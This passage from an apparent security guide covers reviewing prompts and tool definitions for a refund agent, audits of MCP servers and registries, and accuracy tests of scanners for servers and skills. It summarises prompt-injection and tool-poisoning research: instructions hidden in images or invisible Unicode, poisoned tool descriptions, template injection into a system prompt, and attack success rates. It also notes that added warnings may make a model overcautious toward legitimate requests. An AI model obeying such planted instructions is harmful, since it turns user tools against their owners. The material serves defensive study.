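The $200 limit (20,000 cents) applies to the total refunded on an order. Under the design review's version, it applied to each request, so a customer could have collected $1,000 through five $200 refunds. People often notice gaps like this only when they turn a policy into code.

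`FOR UPDATE` locks the order's record so that two simultaneous requests cannot both pass the check. The handler also records the refund before paying it. If the program crashes between these steps, the customer goes unpaid until staff notice, but paying first could leave a payment that the next check does not count. The handler writes its first log entry before validation so that the log includes rejected attempts. For brevity, the code omits the daily ceiling and the staff queue.

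### Reviewing prompts and tool definitions

A prompt change should go through the same repository and approval process as a code change. For the refund agent, two people should approve it: the head of support, who owns the refund policy, and an engineer who knows which tools the prompt can trigger. The running agent should load only the approved version, with no web console for quick edits. A later section covers xAI's trouble with unreviewed edits to its Grok chatbot's prompt, which shows why the system should enforce this rule.

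Reading a diff of natural language takes a different kind of attention from reading code. Suppose a colleague proposes this change to make the agent sound friendlier:

```diff
- Refund damaged items only after the customer sends a photo.
+ Refund damaged items promptly. Ask for a photo if the damage is unclear.
```

The new wording removes a condition. A customer who describes the damage clearly may now receive a refund without a photo, and the model decides what counts as clear. The reviewer should add to the test cases at least one ticket that the two versions would handle differently. Keeping each rule on its own line also makes small edits easier to spot than in a long paragraph.

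A rule belongs in code if code can check it and breaking it would cost money or expose data. In this example, the handler can check whether the ticket has an attachment, leaving the model to judge whether the photo shows a broken lamp. The prompt can also repeat a rule enforced in code so that the agent explains the policy correctly to customers.

Prompts should never contain secrets, because the model may repeat anything it reads and prompts also end up in logs, test files and repositories. For the same reason, reviewers should check every place where a template inserts a variable. Padilla found a server that inserted a tool's input directly into its system prompt, so callers could add their own instructions. The maintainer's patch escapes the characters that separate parts of the template. Escaping is weaker protection than a parameterised query because a model can follow an instruction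 that contains no special characters, so keeping outsiders' text out of the system prompt is safer.

Reviewers can miss text written in characters that most editors do not display. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to each character, includes a group of these that can spell out whole sentences, and a model may still read them. An automated check can reject any character outside an approved set and report its number, with exceptions for languages and emoji that need invisible joining characters. The retailer should run this check on its own prompts and on the email provider's tool definitions.

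Researchers disagree about how much a tool definition should do. Shi and colleagues added security warnings to the definitions of vulnerable tools and tested GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, on 792 malicious prompts. Attacks succeeded in 56.6% of trials without a warning and 6.7% with a warning about the tool's actual flaw. With a warning about the wrong flaw, the rate was 9.9%, which suggests that much of the benefit came from making the model more cautious in general. When the model also had to reconsider each call, the rate fell to 0.04%. All the prompts were malicious, so the experiment did not measure how many legitimate requests the extra caution would block.

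Hao and Tan (2026), in *MCP Pitfall Lab*, classify putting policy in a tool description as a developer mistake, because it teaches the agent to follow instructions from a channel that attackers can also use. Keeping policy out of descriptions is the better default for tools a team writes itself, since the team can put the rule in the handler. Warnings make more sense for a third-party server whose code the team cannot change. Even then, a determined attacker may find wording that gets around them, as attackers did with most of the published defences in the experiment described earlier.

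### What the audits found

Padilla's audit tested live internet servers. In four runs between 15 and 24 July 2026, Padilla gathered candidate addresses from eleven sources, including certificate logs and package registries, and confirmed 640 MCP servers. The program Corvus then probed 414 of them for nine kinds of weakness. Padilla checked the stronger signals by hand and reported 68 vulnerabilities, of which 19 were public at the time of writing.

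The confirmed vulnerabilities are better evidence than the program's raw signals, whose accuracy Padilla has not yet measured. But some confirmed cases also rest on inference. One server took 11.9 seconds to respond when asked to fetch the cloud metadata address, compared with 0.3 seconds for a comparison request. Padilla concludes from this delay that cloud credentials were accessible. The delay suggests that the server tried to connect, but a blocked connection can also be slow, and Padilla deliberately retrieved nothing.

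In the audit, 380 of the 414 servers (91.8%) lacked OAuth, a standard system for granting one program limited access to another. Some of these used fixed tokens or API keys instead, so not all were open to everyone. In the 21 July run, 106 of the 464 servers confirmed by then (23%) offered tools without requiring any credential.

Selection probably inflates the OAuth figure too. Padilla left out 226 confirmed servers, some because they refused every probe, and such servers are more likely to have proper authentication. The share without OAuth would be 59% if all 226 used it and 95% if none did. Padilla also writes that testing was limited to servers with no authentication requirement, in which case the choice of servers explains much of the result. The population also changes quickly, and 193 of those 464 servers were gone three days later. The audit did not cover servers that run only on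 a user's own machine.

Hao and Tan deliberately built servers with known mistakes. They defined six, including unrestricted recipients or web addresses, missing checks on the server, missing audit logs, and text from images that ends up in tool calls. They then attacked agents in three workflows, for email, documents and cryptocurrency, using four older OpenAI models. Attacks succeeded in 31.9% of 2,579 completed runs. Instructions hidden in images succeeded most often (38.7%), and poisoned tool definitions least often (22.6%). Because the mistakes were deliberate, these rates don't measure how common such mistakes are.

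Fixes averaging 27 lines per server, mostly lists of permitted values, checks and logging, removed all 29 findings of the researchers' code checker. In one test, an image contained an attacker's destination for a message. The original server sent the message there in all five runs. The corrected server still sent its message every time, but never to the attacker's destination.

Attacks on the complete workflows gave a less tidy picture.

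| Workflow | Attack success before fixes | After fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Email | 33.3% | 0% |
| Cryptocurrency | 75.0% | 50.0% |
| Documents | 8.3% | 25.0% |

Hao and Tan attribute the worse result for documents to changes in the agent's behaviour that code checks cannot detect, but it could also be due to chance. They report 36 runs for each workflow, and even if each version had 36 runs, the difference is three successes against nine. The cryptocurrency result is harder to dismiss. A server with no remaining findings still let half the attacks through, so a clean report from a code checker is weak evidence of safety.

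Real repairs are also larger than those in the laboratory. The fixes that Shi and colleagues examined changed an average of about 204 lines in three files, though a few long fixes may have raised that average, and some commits may include unrelated changes. Four of 41 fixes left the flaw exploitable, which is reason enough to repeat the original attack after every repair.

In the most often cited early study, *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance* (2025), Hasan, Li and colleagues collected 1,899 open-source servers in March 2025 but scanned only the 583 with at least ten GitHub stars. SonarQube, a general code scanner, found vulnerabilities in 42 of these (7.2%). Exposed credentials were the most common kind, affecting 3.6%. They also ran a scanner designed for MCP on a random sample, and it reported possible tool poisoning in four of the 73 servers it scanned successfully (5.5%).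 With so few cases, the true rate among similar servers could plausibly be between about 2% and 13%.

The 7.2% probably understates the share of servers with flaws, because a scanner counts only the flaws it can recognise. SonarQube found eight kinds of vulnerability, but not command injection or path traversal, which make up two-thirds of the reports that Shi and colleagues collected.

### Static, dynamic and manual review

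| Method | Finds well | Tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Static analysis | Paths from an argument to a dangerous operation, even in rarely used code; keys left in files | Whether an attack would work in practice; settings outside the code |
| Dynamic testing | Flaws that work on a running server, including missing authentication | Code that the tests never reach; servers that the tester cannot set up or log in to |
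| Manual review | Wrong rules, missing ownership checks, excessive permissions | Whatever the reviewer overlooks; it is also slow |

Manual review can find problems that a scanner misses. While setting up servers for scanning, Hasan and colleagues noticed one that required access to the user's entire disk to read notes, and another that approved sensitive operations automatically. The MCP scanner reported neither, because it reads tool descriptions and not the code.

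Static and dynamic methods work well in sequence. Sun and colleagues' system traces paths through the code, then runs the server with an agent and refines its prompts until an attack succeeds or the system stops. Across 39,884 repositories, it confirmed 106 previously unknown vulnerabilities. Testing flaws this way removes most false alarms, but a flaw that the system cannot trigger may still be real.

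Zha and colleagues ran five analysers on the same 100 servers and tried to reproduce every reported flaw by hand. Their own analyser was the most precise, with 124 of 150 reports confirmed. But it missed 43 real flaws in single tools that Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard found, and 44 that a language model found by reading the code without special preparation. With its filters switched off, their analyser produced 519 reports and found 44 more real flaws. A registry with thousands of servers needs the filters, but a retailer with a handful of handlers has time to read the extra reports and should use more than one analyser.

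None of these comparisons measured how many flaws a human reviewer misses. The retailer can estimate this for its own team by planting known flaws in a copy of the refund handler and counting how many the reviewers miss.

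## Registry censuses: what MCP servers contain and how often they change

The retailer can audit its own refund handler line by line, but another company wrote the email server. Before installing a server from a registry, a team wants to know how often such servers have serious flaws and whether the server it reviews today will change by next month. Several studies have scanned whole catalogues to find out. Their headline rates range from about 1% to over 90%, mostly because the studies counted different things.

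### A census of the official registry

For *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) downloaded the entire official MCP registry in August 2026. The registry held 21,643 servers and 72,606 version records, the oldest from September 2025. Kraishan could fetch source code for 14,353 of the servers (66.3%). A scanner searched up to 40 files per repository for 31 text patterns covering eight classes of weakness. The flaw rates exclude the servers whose code Kraishan could not fetch, rather than counting them as clean.

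The scanner flagged 2,183 servers (15.2%), including 1,599 (11.1%) for something in a high-severity class. Pattern matching raises many false alarms, so Kraishan checked a sample by hand: 42 findings from each of the seven classes that had any, and 120 files in which the scanner had found nothing. Of the 294 findings, 165 were real. These 414 labels give each class a measured precision, the share of its findings that are real, and the correction is a multiplication:

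corrected prevalence = (servers flagged ÷ servers scanned) × precision

The scanner flagged 152 of 14,353 servers (1.06%) for command injection. Only 7 of the 42 sampled findings were real, so the corrected rate is 0.18% (1.06% × 7/42). The scanner flagged 9.57% of servers for unauthenticated exposure, which means that a server listens on every network interface, switches authentication off or accepts requests from any website. Of the 42 findings sampled in this category, 30 were real, so the corrected rate is 6.83%.

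| Class | Flagged | Precision | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthenticated network exposure | 9.57% | 0.71 | 6.83% |
| Unpinned dependency | 2.96% | 0.93 | 2.75% |
| Unchecked outgoing request (SSRF) | 1.33% | 0.71 | 0.95% |
| Command injection | 1.06% | 0.17 | 0.18% |
| Overly broad authority | 0.88% | 0.24 | 0.21% |
| Insecure handling of secrets | 0.69% | 0.38 | 0.26% |
| Token passthrough | 0.68% | 0.79 | 0.54% |
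| Tool poisoning | 0% | No findings to check | None |

Command injection drops from fourth place to last among the classes with findings. The combined rate for all high-severity classes falls from 11.1% to about 7.6%, nearly all of it unauthenticated exposure. Kraishan concludes from the precision figures that alarms about unpinned dependencies are reliable enough to block a build, but alarms about command injection need a data-flow check before anyone works on them.

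The correction removes false alarms but does not add back flaws the scanner missed, so Kraishan treats the results as lower bounds. The true figures may be much higher. Two of the 120 unflagged files (1.7%) contained a real problem, and the scanner left more than 240,000 files unflagged. If the 120 are typical, the scanner missed a problem in around 4,000 files, almost as many as its 4,719 findings. An estimate from two cases is very rough, but both were token passthrough, so the 0.54% figure for that class could be far too low. One person did all the labelling, so there is no way to tell how often a second reader would have disagreed.

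### No overt tool poisoning

The scanner found no tool poisoning in 14,353 servers. If it missed no cases, the true rate would be below about 0.03%, with 95% confidence. This is good evidence that the crude attacks in published demonstrations are rare in the official registry, but it doesn't prove there are none. The scanner looks for familiar wording, such as an order to ignore earlier instructions or to read a credential file first, and an attacker can use other words. Kraishan had no real cases to test the scanner on, so could not measure how many it misses.

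The 0.03% limit is too low, because the scanner recovered tool definitions from only 4,238 of the 13,051 repositories. Zero cases in 4,238 puts the upper limit nearer 0.09%. A remote server can also send its clients definitions that differ from those in its public code.

Two other studies did report suspicious definitions. Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, collected 67,057 entries from six registries in June and July 2025 and found 18 servers with suspicious descriptions. Most were demonstrations, including one deliberately vulnerable teaching project. Five had descriptions that only contained instructions for the model to call another tool, which can go wrong when two servers offer tools with the same name.

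Padilla's audit of 414 live servers put 47 in a class called tool poisoning, but this is not a count of poisoned servers because the class is much broader than its name suggests. It includes servers whose tool list changed during a session without notice, and servers that returned a fake tool definition the tester had sent them. A tool that simply repeats its input could therefore qualify.

### How often the registry entry changes

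Kraishan compared successive versions of the 8,900 servers that had published more than one version. Of these, 51.1% changed their description, packages or remote address. For 40.6%, at least one change was silent, meaning that every identifier stayed the same while the meaning or destination changed. 370 servers (4.2%) moved their remote endpoint to a different host under the same name, and a client that has already installed such a server gets no notice. Kraishan expects that most of these moves were routine, but nothing in the registry or the client distinguishes a migration from a takeover.

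"Silent drift" is usually less serious than the term suggests. About nine in ten of the servers in that group had changed their description, which the registry limits to 100 characters, and a corrected typo counts as much as a new purpose. The 51.1% also covers only servers with more than one version. The servers that changed make up about 21% of the whole registry.

Bharti (2026) found fairly similar results in a second study of the same registry, *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, which reconstructed 120 snapshots from 30 April to 28 July 2026. Of the 18,748 servers with enough observations, 75.2% had entries that never changed, and the 5% that changed most often accounted for 61% of all changes.

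Because of this concentration, extrapolating from the daily rate overestimates drift. On a typical day 1.47% of entries changed. If every server had that same independent chance of changing each day, 1 − (1 − 0.0147)^30, or about 36%, would have changed within 30 days. Only 11.9% did, because the same servers kept changing. Descriptions alone changed for 3.3% of servers in 30 days. New servers changed most often. In a group that Bharti could follow for ten weeks, the rate fell from 20.2 changes per 1,000 server-days in the first week to 6.9 in the tenth.

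### What the registry does not record

None of the 72,606 version records contains a tool definition, because the registry's format has no place for one. A server can therefore change the tool definitions that a model reads without the change appearing in the registry.

To see those changes, researchers have to install old versions or contact live servers. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu et al., 2026) examined 9,273 versions of 515 servers. By the latest version, developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and removed 22.1%. Most of this is presumably ordinary development, but it can still break an agent. When the researchers simulated such changes, GPT-5.4 did 13.7% worse at its tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.6 14.4% worse. They also tested remote servers on Smithery, a hosting platform, every week for three months, and the share that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0%.

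Behaviour can change even when the version number does not. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeID*, sent the same test inputs to 59 tools on 16 published servers eleven times over eleven weeks. Seven tools changed their responses although the researchers had fixed the versions, three of them after a reinstall of the same version. The sample is too small to give a general rate, but it does show that a version number doesn't fully determine what a tool will do. (How pinning works, and how it fails, comes later.)

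### Drift and stars as warning signs

Among the 6,699 servers with several versions and available source, the odds of a high-severity finding were 2.96 times as high for servers with silent drift as for stable ones (95% interval 2.56 to 3.42). Odds are the number of servers with a finding divided by the number without. For example, if 8% of the stable servers had a finding, about 20% of the drifting ones would.

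The obvious explanations for this correlation don't involve drift causing flaws. Kraishan suggests that a careless development process produces both. Size and age could also contribute, since a large codebase gives the scanner more chances to find a match and an old server has had more time to change. In a separate model of the whole scanned population, size and age both raised the odds of a serious finding, and Kraishan did not adjust the 2.96 for either. Keeping a server's description fixed would not remove flaws such as an open port. Drift is still a good reason to look at a server more closely, because anyone can see it without the source code.

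GitHub stars are even less useful to a buyer. The rank correlation between stars and findings was 0.008, practically zero. The most popular tenth of servers had the lowest rate of serious findings (7.5%) and the second-least popular tenth had the highest (18.6%), but there was no steady trend between them. About half the servers had no stars.

Popularity helps somewhat when the model holds size and age fixed. A server with 1,000 stars then has about a fifth of the odds of an identical server with none. But popular servers tend to be larger, and by the model's coefficients, about 13 times as many scanned files would cancel that advantage. Stars, size, age, maintenance and licence together explained very little of the variation between servers.

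### Re-auditing by drift rank

Even if a few servers make most of the changes, auditing only those servers can miss most of the ones that change later. Bharti ranked servers by past changes and tested how well auditing the top 5% would catch later changes. For descriptions, the top 5% contained only 19% to 22% of the known servers that later changed, and 9% to 12% when servers that arrived after the ranking were also counted.

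Past description changes predict future ones. Servers that changed their description in the first half of the period were 4.8 times as likely to change it in the second. But only 5% of servers had changed their description by the time Bharti ranked them. Checking 5% of servers would therefore cover all of these, and any further checks would go to servers that the ranking cannot tell apart. New servers, which change most, have no history to rank.

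Bharti recommends storing a hash of each description, rechecking the description whenever its hash changes, and rechecking the full catalogue on a schedule. In a catalogue of about 19,000 entries, some 39 descriptions would need rechecking each day because they had changed. Rechecking the full catalogue would add about 2,700 checks a day if done weekly, or 630 if done monthly.

Bharti has a commercial interest in this conclusion, as the owner of mcpindex.ai, a paid service that issues verdicts on registry descriptions. Constant rechecking is the sort of work such a service sells. Bharti discloses this, and other researchers can recompute the main drift figures from released data. They cannot check the figures about the service itself, but those figures are unfavorable to it. Of 18,543 verdicts, 747 (4.0%) applied to text that was no longer published, and half of those were already out of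 date when the scanner issued them.

The public data support the argument against ranking, but they cover only the 100-character blurb, not the tool definitions. The argument also matters less to the retailer than to the operator of a catalogue, because a company with ten servers can check all of them without ranking them.

### Why the rates differ

| Study | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
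| Li and Gao | Servers with a code flaw that a general scanner recognised | 1.2% to 4.4%, depending on the registry |
| Hasan and colleagues | Servers with a vulnerability that a general scanner recognised | 7.2% of 583 servers with at least ten stars |
| Kraishan | Servers with a high-severity pattern, corrected for false alarms | About 7.6% of 14,353 |
| Guo and colleagues | Servers whose code calls a sensitive function | 51% of 8,060 |
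| Padilla | Live servers without OAuth | 91.8% of 414 |

The largest gaps come from differences in definition. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2025) analysed 8,401 projects (8,060 servers and 341 clients) from six marketplaces. It flagged 4,095 servers for calling functions that make network requests, run commands, handle files or perform similar operations. An email server has to make network requests, so this count measures what servers can do and is weak evidence of how many have flaws.

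Studies also use different detectors, even for flaws they call by the same name. Kraishan's corrected rate for command injection is 0.18%, while Padilla reported it on 38 of 414 servers, or 9.2%. Padilla probed live servers, included SQL injection in the class and did not correct the count for false alarms. Zha and colleagues, whose analyser also checks for attacks that chain several tools, obtained 27,123 reports from 10,121 servers, about eight times as many per server as in Kraishan's scan.

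Studies even define precision differently. Li and Gao checked 41 flagged servers and confirmed 37. They counted a flaw as real if a tool's argument reached a dangerous operation without validation. Kraishan counted every undecidable case as a false alarm.

Rates also depend on which listings a study counts. Guo and colleagues discarded more than half of the listings they collected as placeholders, inactive copies or otherwise of little value, so a rate for all listings would differ considerably from a rate for working servers. Some of their figures need caution because the paper gives two different totals for the raw listings and reports that 21.9% of the valid servers had been inactive for over a year, although MCP was less than ten months old when data collection ended.

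*What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (Afsar, 2026) measured how hand-picking servers affects the results. Of 400 servers drawn at random from the registry's local npm packages, 48.8% started and completed a first exchange with a client, compared with 16 of 24 hand-picked ones (67%). Afsar tried each server once and supplied no credentials, so some that failed would probably have worked for a real user.

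The denominator can change a rate fivefold. The scanner in *My Credentials, Please* (2026) flagged 2,818 servers for potential vulnerabilities, which is 66% of the 4,292 servers it could analyse but 13.4% of the 21,097 in the catalogue.

These studies are therefore useful for deciding what to check, but no single number from them gives the chance that the retailer's email server has a flaw.

### Who controls the name

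Li and Gao also looked at repository ownership, which code scanners don't check. Four of the registries they studied only list links, nearly all to GitHub. When someone deletes a GitHub account, anyone can register its name after 90 days and recreate the old repository under a listing that users already trust. Li and Gao found 212 listings vulnerable to this kind of takeover. Another 304 pointed to accounts whose owners had since renamed them. GitHub redirects those links to the renamed account, but only until someone else takes the old name.

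Look-alike names are also common. On npm, the main catalogue of JavaScript packages, the researchers found 408 groups of MCP packages whose names differed only in an added part such as "-mcp" or "-mcp-server". In 80.6% of the groups, the packages had different maintainers. Many are probably honest projects with obvious names, but a user could easily install the wrong one.

### An intake procedure for third-party servers

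These findings suggest a procedure that the retailer can run before it connects any outside server.

1. Inventory. List every server, including those that developers connected for their own use. Record its registry name, its exact version or endpoint address, the agents that use it and an employee who is responsible for it. Start the server before relying on it, since many listed ones don't work.
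2. Source. Find the code, scan it with a tool that follows data flows, and read the handlers for the tools the agent will call. Check first for open network access, which was by far the most common serious weakness in the census. Often there is no code to install: by 22 August 2026, Afsar found, 49.7% of registry entries offered only a remote service. For these, the retailer can ask the provider for evidence of its own reviews and should limit what it sends.
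3. Owner. Start from the provider's own website and follow its link to the package or endpoint, instead of searching the registry by name. Confirm that the GitHub link doesn't redirect from an older account and that the package's maintainers belong to the provider.
4. Permissions. Write down each tool and credential the agent needs and disable the rest. The email server needs one tool and a token that can only send messages. MCP lets a server label a tool as read-only or destructive, but 58.8% of the tools in Afsar's sample had no such labels, and a hostile server can label its tools falsely.
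5. Tool definitions. Request the full list of tools, have someone read it, and store the exact text with its hash. The client should compare the hash each time it loads the definitions. It must prepare the text in the same way every time: Bharti once got 34 false alarms among 781 mismatches because one program removed surrounding spaces before hashing and another didn't. A few harmless test calls with stored answers can reveal some changes in behaviour. In a small trial by Chen and colleagues, such checks cut the number of tasks corrupted by altered tools from 15 to 9 out of 16. They cannot detect a server that answers correctly and copies the data elsewhere.
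6. Triggers. Decide in advance which events reopen the review and what the client does in the meantime.

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| A tool definition differs from the stored text | Client disables the tool; a reviewer compares the two texts |
| The endpoint moves to another host | Client disconnects; repeat the owner check |
| The maintainer or repository address changes | Hold all updates; repeat the owner check |
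| The provider releases a new version | Keep the old one; repeat the source and definition checks |
| The server requests a new permission | Return to design review |
| Six months pass without any of these | Repeat the whole intake |

The six-month limit is a judgement, since none of these studies measured which interval works best. If the retailer uses ten servers that change as often as those in Bharti's data, about one registry entry will change each month, so the workload should be modest. Tool definitions may change more or less often, and the retailer will soon be able to tell from its own records.

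The email provider can still change its private code without setting off any trigger. The head of security accepted that risk in the threat table. In practice, the amount of customer data the client sends limits the risk.

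## Controlled tests of scanners for servers and skills

The retailer scans a server's code as part of the intake procedure, and some registries publish scan results beside each listing. How far to trust those results depends on the scanner's recall (the share of malicious items it flags) and its false positive rate (the share of harmless items it flags). Published figures vary widely. Cisco's Skill Scanner had a recall of 91% in one study and 6.4% in another.

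### What each type of scanner reads

Pattern scanners search for text or byte sequences that their developers associate with attacks. Many use rules written in YARA, a language for describing such patterns. These scanners are fast and work offline, but they find only what someone anticipated, and they raise many false alarms, as Kraishan's registry census showed. Scanners for MCP servers often apply such rules to tool definitions. *MCP-DPT* (2026), a survey of MCP defences, describes several scanners that read these definitions before the agent runs, including MCP-Scan and Cisco's MCP Scanner.

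Malware scanners compare files with known malware. VirusTotal, a widely used service, collects verdicts from about 70 antivirus engines and checks web addresses against reputation lists. It can recognise a password-stealing script that someone has already reported, but there is no malware to match if a skill's only harmful content is a sentence telling the agent to forward invoices.

Language-model judges read a skill's instructions and assess whether its requests fit its stated purpose. Their verdicts depend on the material they receive and on the underlying model. Sun and colleagues traced false alarms from Cisco's MCP Scanner to a judge that read tool descriptions but not code, so it labelled legitimately powerful tools unsafe. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) reports that one skill scanner's false positive rate varied considerably when only the underlying model changed.

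Most scanners of these three types read text and code but ignore images. *MMSkillRisk* (2026) tested five skill scanners on 36 skills with malicious instructions hidden in their teaching images. No scanner flagged more than 11.1% of the skills, and most alerts concerned content that was also in the clean versions.

Sandbox scanners run the skill in an isolated environment and record what happens. Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026, *The Devil Wears Markdown*) built a system in which an agent tries out the skill with dummy data for up to five minutes. The sandbox logs system calls, network traffic and changes to files. The agent skips dangerous steps but records the instructions for them. A skill that waits for a particular date or a real credential may do nothing suspicious in that time.

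Recorded behaviour also needs interpreting. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (King, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied the default rules of Falco, a monitoring tool for Linux servers, to recordings of agent sessions. At least one rule fired in every session, harmless or malicious, because agents routinely open command shells and write hidden temporary files.

### How far scanners agree

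ClawHub is the public skill registry for OpenClaw, an open-source agent. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) compared the results of a language-model scanner, a static scanner and VirusTotal for 61,990 ClawHub listings. At least one scanner flagged 24,148 listings, but all three flagged only 446. The language-model scanner alone flagged 15,874. It labelled nearly all the listings it flagged "suspicious" and only one "malicious".

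*ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) found much the same in a snapshot of 67,453 skills taken three weeks earlier. Its three scanners were a static scanner, VirusTotal and NVIDIA's SkillSpector, which combines code patterns with a language model. Of the 35,600 skills flagged by any scanner, 81.9% were flagged by only one. Both studies examined the same registry, so this result does not independently confirm the first.

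Koc and colleagues also measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two scanners agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they agree perfectly. The static scanner and SkillSpector gave the same verdict on 55.1% of skills. Given how many skills each one flagged, chance alone would produce 51.1%, so:

kappa = (0.551 − 0.511) ÷ (1 − 0.511) = 0.082

This was the highest value for any pair, but it understates the agreement between these two scanners. SkillSpector flagged 49% of all skills and the static scanner 7%, so kappa could not have exceeded about 0.14 even if SkillSpector had flagged every skill the static scanner did. VirusTotal and the static scanner are a better test because they flagged similar numbers of skills. Their kappa could have reached about 0.91 but was 0.054.

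The scanners disagree largely because they examine different things. VirusTotal flagged 72.8% of the 206 skills that the registry judged malicious, while SkillSpector flagged 6.8%. Among skills judged merely suspicious, SkillSpector flagged 75.3% and VirusTotal 12.7%. But the registry's judge was a language model that had seen the scanners' results, so these percentages don't measure accuracy. Some of the researchers work for NVIDIA or for the foundation behind OpenClaw.

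A third study, of a different marketplace, tested whether flagged skills still look suspicious when judged alongside the surrounding project. In *Context Matters*, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) ran five scanners on 27,111 skills. At least one scanner flagged 8,402 of them, and all five flagged 33. The researchers then examined 2,887 pairings of a skill with its GitHub repository, using skills from their wider collection that both Cisco's scanner and a GPT-5.3 judge had flagged. A language model read parts of the documentation and code to see whether the skill fitted the project. Only 15 pairings (0.52%) remained suspicious.

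Many alarms evidently have innocent explanations. A deployment skill in a deployment project, for example, has good reason to run commands. But 0.52% may be well below the true share of malicious skills. The 15 cases counted were ones where the repository itself looked suspicious, so the count could miss a harmful skill added to a legitimate project. An attacker can also write a convincing README. Two reviewers judged all 18 repositories they could inspect to be benign, but with a sample that small, up to about 15% of the rest could be malicious.

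Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 skills whose listings pointed to seven abandoned repositories that a stranger could take over. Li and Gao found the same weakness in MCP registries.

### Accuracy against labelled sets

Agreement says little about which scanner is right. To measure accuracy, researchers need skills or servers that someone has already labelled.

Truong-Le and colleagues tested scanners on 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills. With its default analysers, Cisco's Skill Scanner flagged 73 of the malicious skills and 33 of the harmless ones. Adding a small language model, Qwen3 8B, made the scanner catch fewer malicious skills and flag more harmless ones. The researchers' own system, which combines patterns, a sandbox and larger language models, flagged 68 malicious skills and five harmless ones. When they varied the evidence given to its models, the sandbox records helped most.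 This supports testing skills by running them, but the system also used a far larger model than the one added to Cisco's scanner.

In one of its five false alarms, the system flagged a research skill that included instructions for installing a vendor's program by downloading and running a script, and that sent an API key to the service that had issued it. In its report, the system rated the installation step benign and scored the recorded behaviour below the threshold for malware, but its final verdict was malware, with a score of 92 out of 100.

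*MaliciousSkillBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a much larger set of 7,505 malicious and 2,235 harmless skills from public collections. Cisco's scanner caught 6.4% of the malicious skills (6.5% in a random test sample) and flagged 0.8% of the harmless ones. The researchers also trained simple classifiers on word frequencies. The best one flagged 9.4% of harmless skills in a random test sample but 62.4% in collections it had not seen in training, so it had partly learned what harmless skills in its training collections look like.

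King and colleagues wrote 82 harmful modifications to real MCP servers and recorded agents using them. They ran Cisco's MCP Scanner offline, with pattern rules only, on the tool definitions from 1,871 sessions. It flagged 15.9% of the sessions in which an attack took effect and 16.3% of the others, so its alerts were essentially useless for telling the two apart. In 52 of the 82 modifications, the attacker changed only the server's code, not the tool definitions, so no scanner that reads only definitions could have detected them. Many of the rest used wording that the rules didn't cover.

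The comparison is somewhat unfair to the scanner because the "other" sessions include some with tampered servers whose attack never took effect, so part of the 16.3% may be correct detections. The comparison also covers only one configuration of the product, which Zha and colleagues ran in a mode that reads source code.

In Xiong and Zhang's study, two annotators examined 180 ClawHub skills without seeing the scanners' results and decided which ones needed human review, a broader category than malicious skills.

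| Study | Scanner and setting | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truong-Le and colleagues | Cisco Skill Scanner, any alert | 91% | 55% |
| Truong-Le and colleagues | Cisco Skill Scanner with Qwen3 8B | 85% | 67% |
| Truong-Le and colleagues | General YARA rules | 91% | 82% |
| Truong-Le and colleagues | Their system, with sandbox | 85% | 8% |
| Wang and colleagues | Cisco Skill Scanner, high severity | 6.4% | 0.8% |
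| Wang and colleagues | SkillFortify, medium severity | 57% | 45% |
| King and colleagues | Cisco MCP Scanner, definitions only | 15.9% | 16.3% |
| Xiong and Zhang | Language-model scanner | 61% | 19% |
| Xiong and Zhang | VirusTotal | 25% | 15% |
| Xiong and Zhang | Static scanner | 22% | 5% |

Xiong and Zhang's figures are estimates for a pool of 276 skills whose files they could match exactly to the scanned versions, so the estimates may not hold for the whole registry. Of the skills in that pool that no scanner had flagged, an estimated 24% still needed review.

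### Why the same scanner scored 91% and 6.4%

Both studies ran Cisco's Skill Scanner without a language model, but they differed in almost everything else.

| | Truong-Le and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What counted as a detection | One alert of any severity | A finding of high or critical severity |
| What the scanner received | The skill with its files | Only the main instruction file |
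| Malicious skills | Two collections | Eleven collections |
| Harmless skills | Two collections, one without an independent check | Five collections with stronger evidence |
| Installation | One version of the scanner | Another version, with an older YARA library than it requires |

The choice of skills cannot explain most of the gap, because both test sets drew on the same collection, MalSkillBench. Roughly 3,400 of the malicious skills in Wang and colleagues' set came from it. Their scanner caught about 480 malicious skills in total, so it caught at most 14% of the ones from MalSkillBench. Truong-Le and colleagues took half of their malicious skills from MalSkillBench, and their scanner missed seven of the 80 malicious skills in the test.

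A third result supports the same conclusion. *SkillSentry* (2026) reports that Cisco's scanner with a language model caught 97% of the malicious skills in another collection, SkillTrustBench, and flagged 54% of the harmless ones. About 2,800 of Wang and colleagues' malicious skills came from that collection, and by the same arithmetic, their configuration caught at most about 17% of those.

The settings therefore affect the results more than the skills do. When Wang and colleagues also counted medium-severity findings, recall doubled, but only to 12.7%. Most of the remaining gap must come from low-severity alerts, the missing scripts and the difference in versions. Neither study tested these separately, so how much each contributes is unknown.

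The 91% also depends on a very low threshold of one alert. In Truong-Le and colleagues' test, malicious and harmless skills each had a median of one alert. Requiring two alerts would have cleared at least half of the malicious skills.

The choice of test skills can still greatly change the results for other scanners. For *MalSkillBench*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) ran each generated malicious skill in a sandbox and kept it only if the attack worked. They also collected 703 malicious skills from public sources, 81% of which came from two accounts. VirusTotal's recall differed by 66 percentage points depending on which skills they counted. It ranked near the top on the public skills and near the bottom on the full set, presumably because most of the public skills belonged to a single campaign.

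Labels are also uncertain. Wang and colleagues had to discard 34 skills that were labeled malicious in one place and harmless in another. In one case, the skill's text was identical in both places, and the labels described different test situations around it.

### When malicious skills are rare

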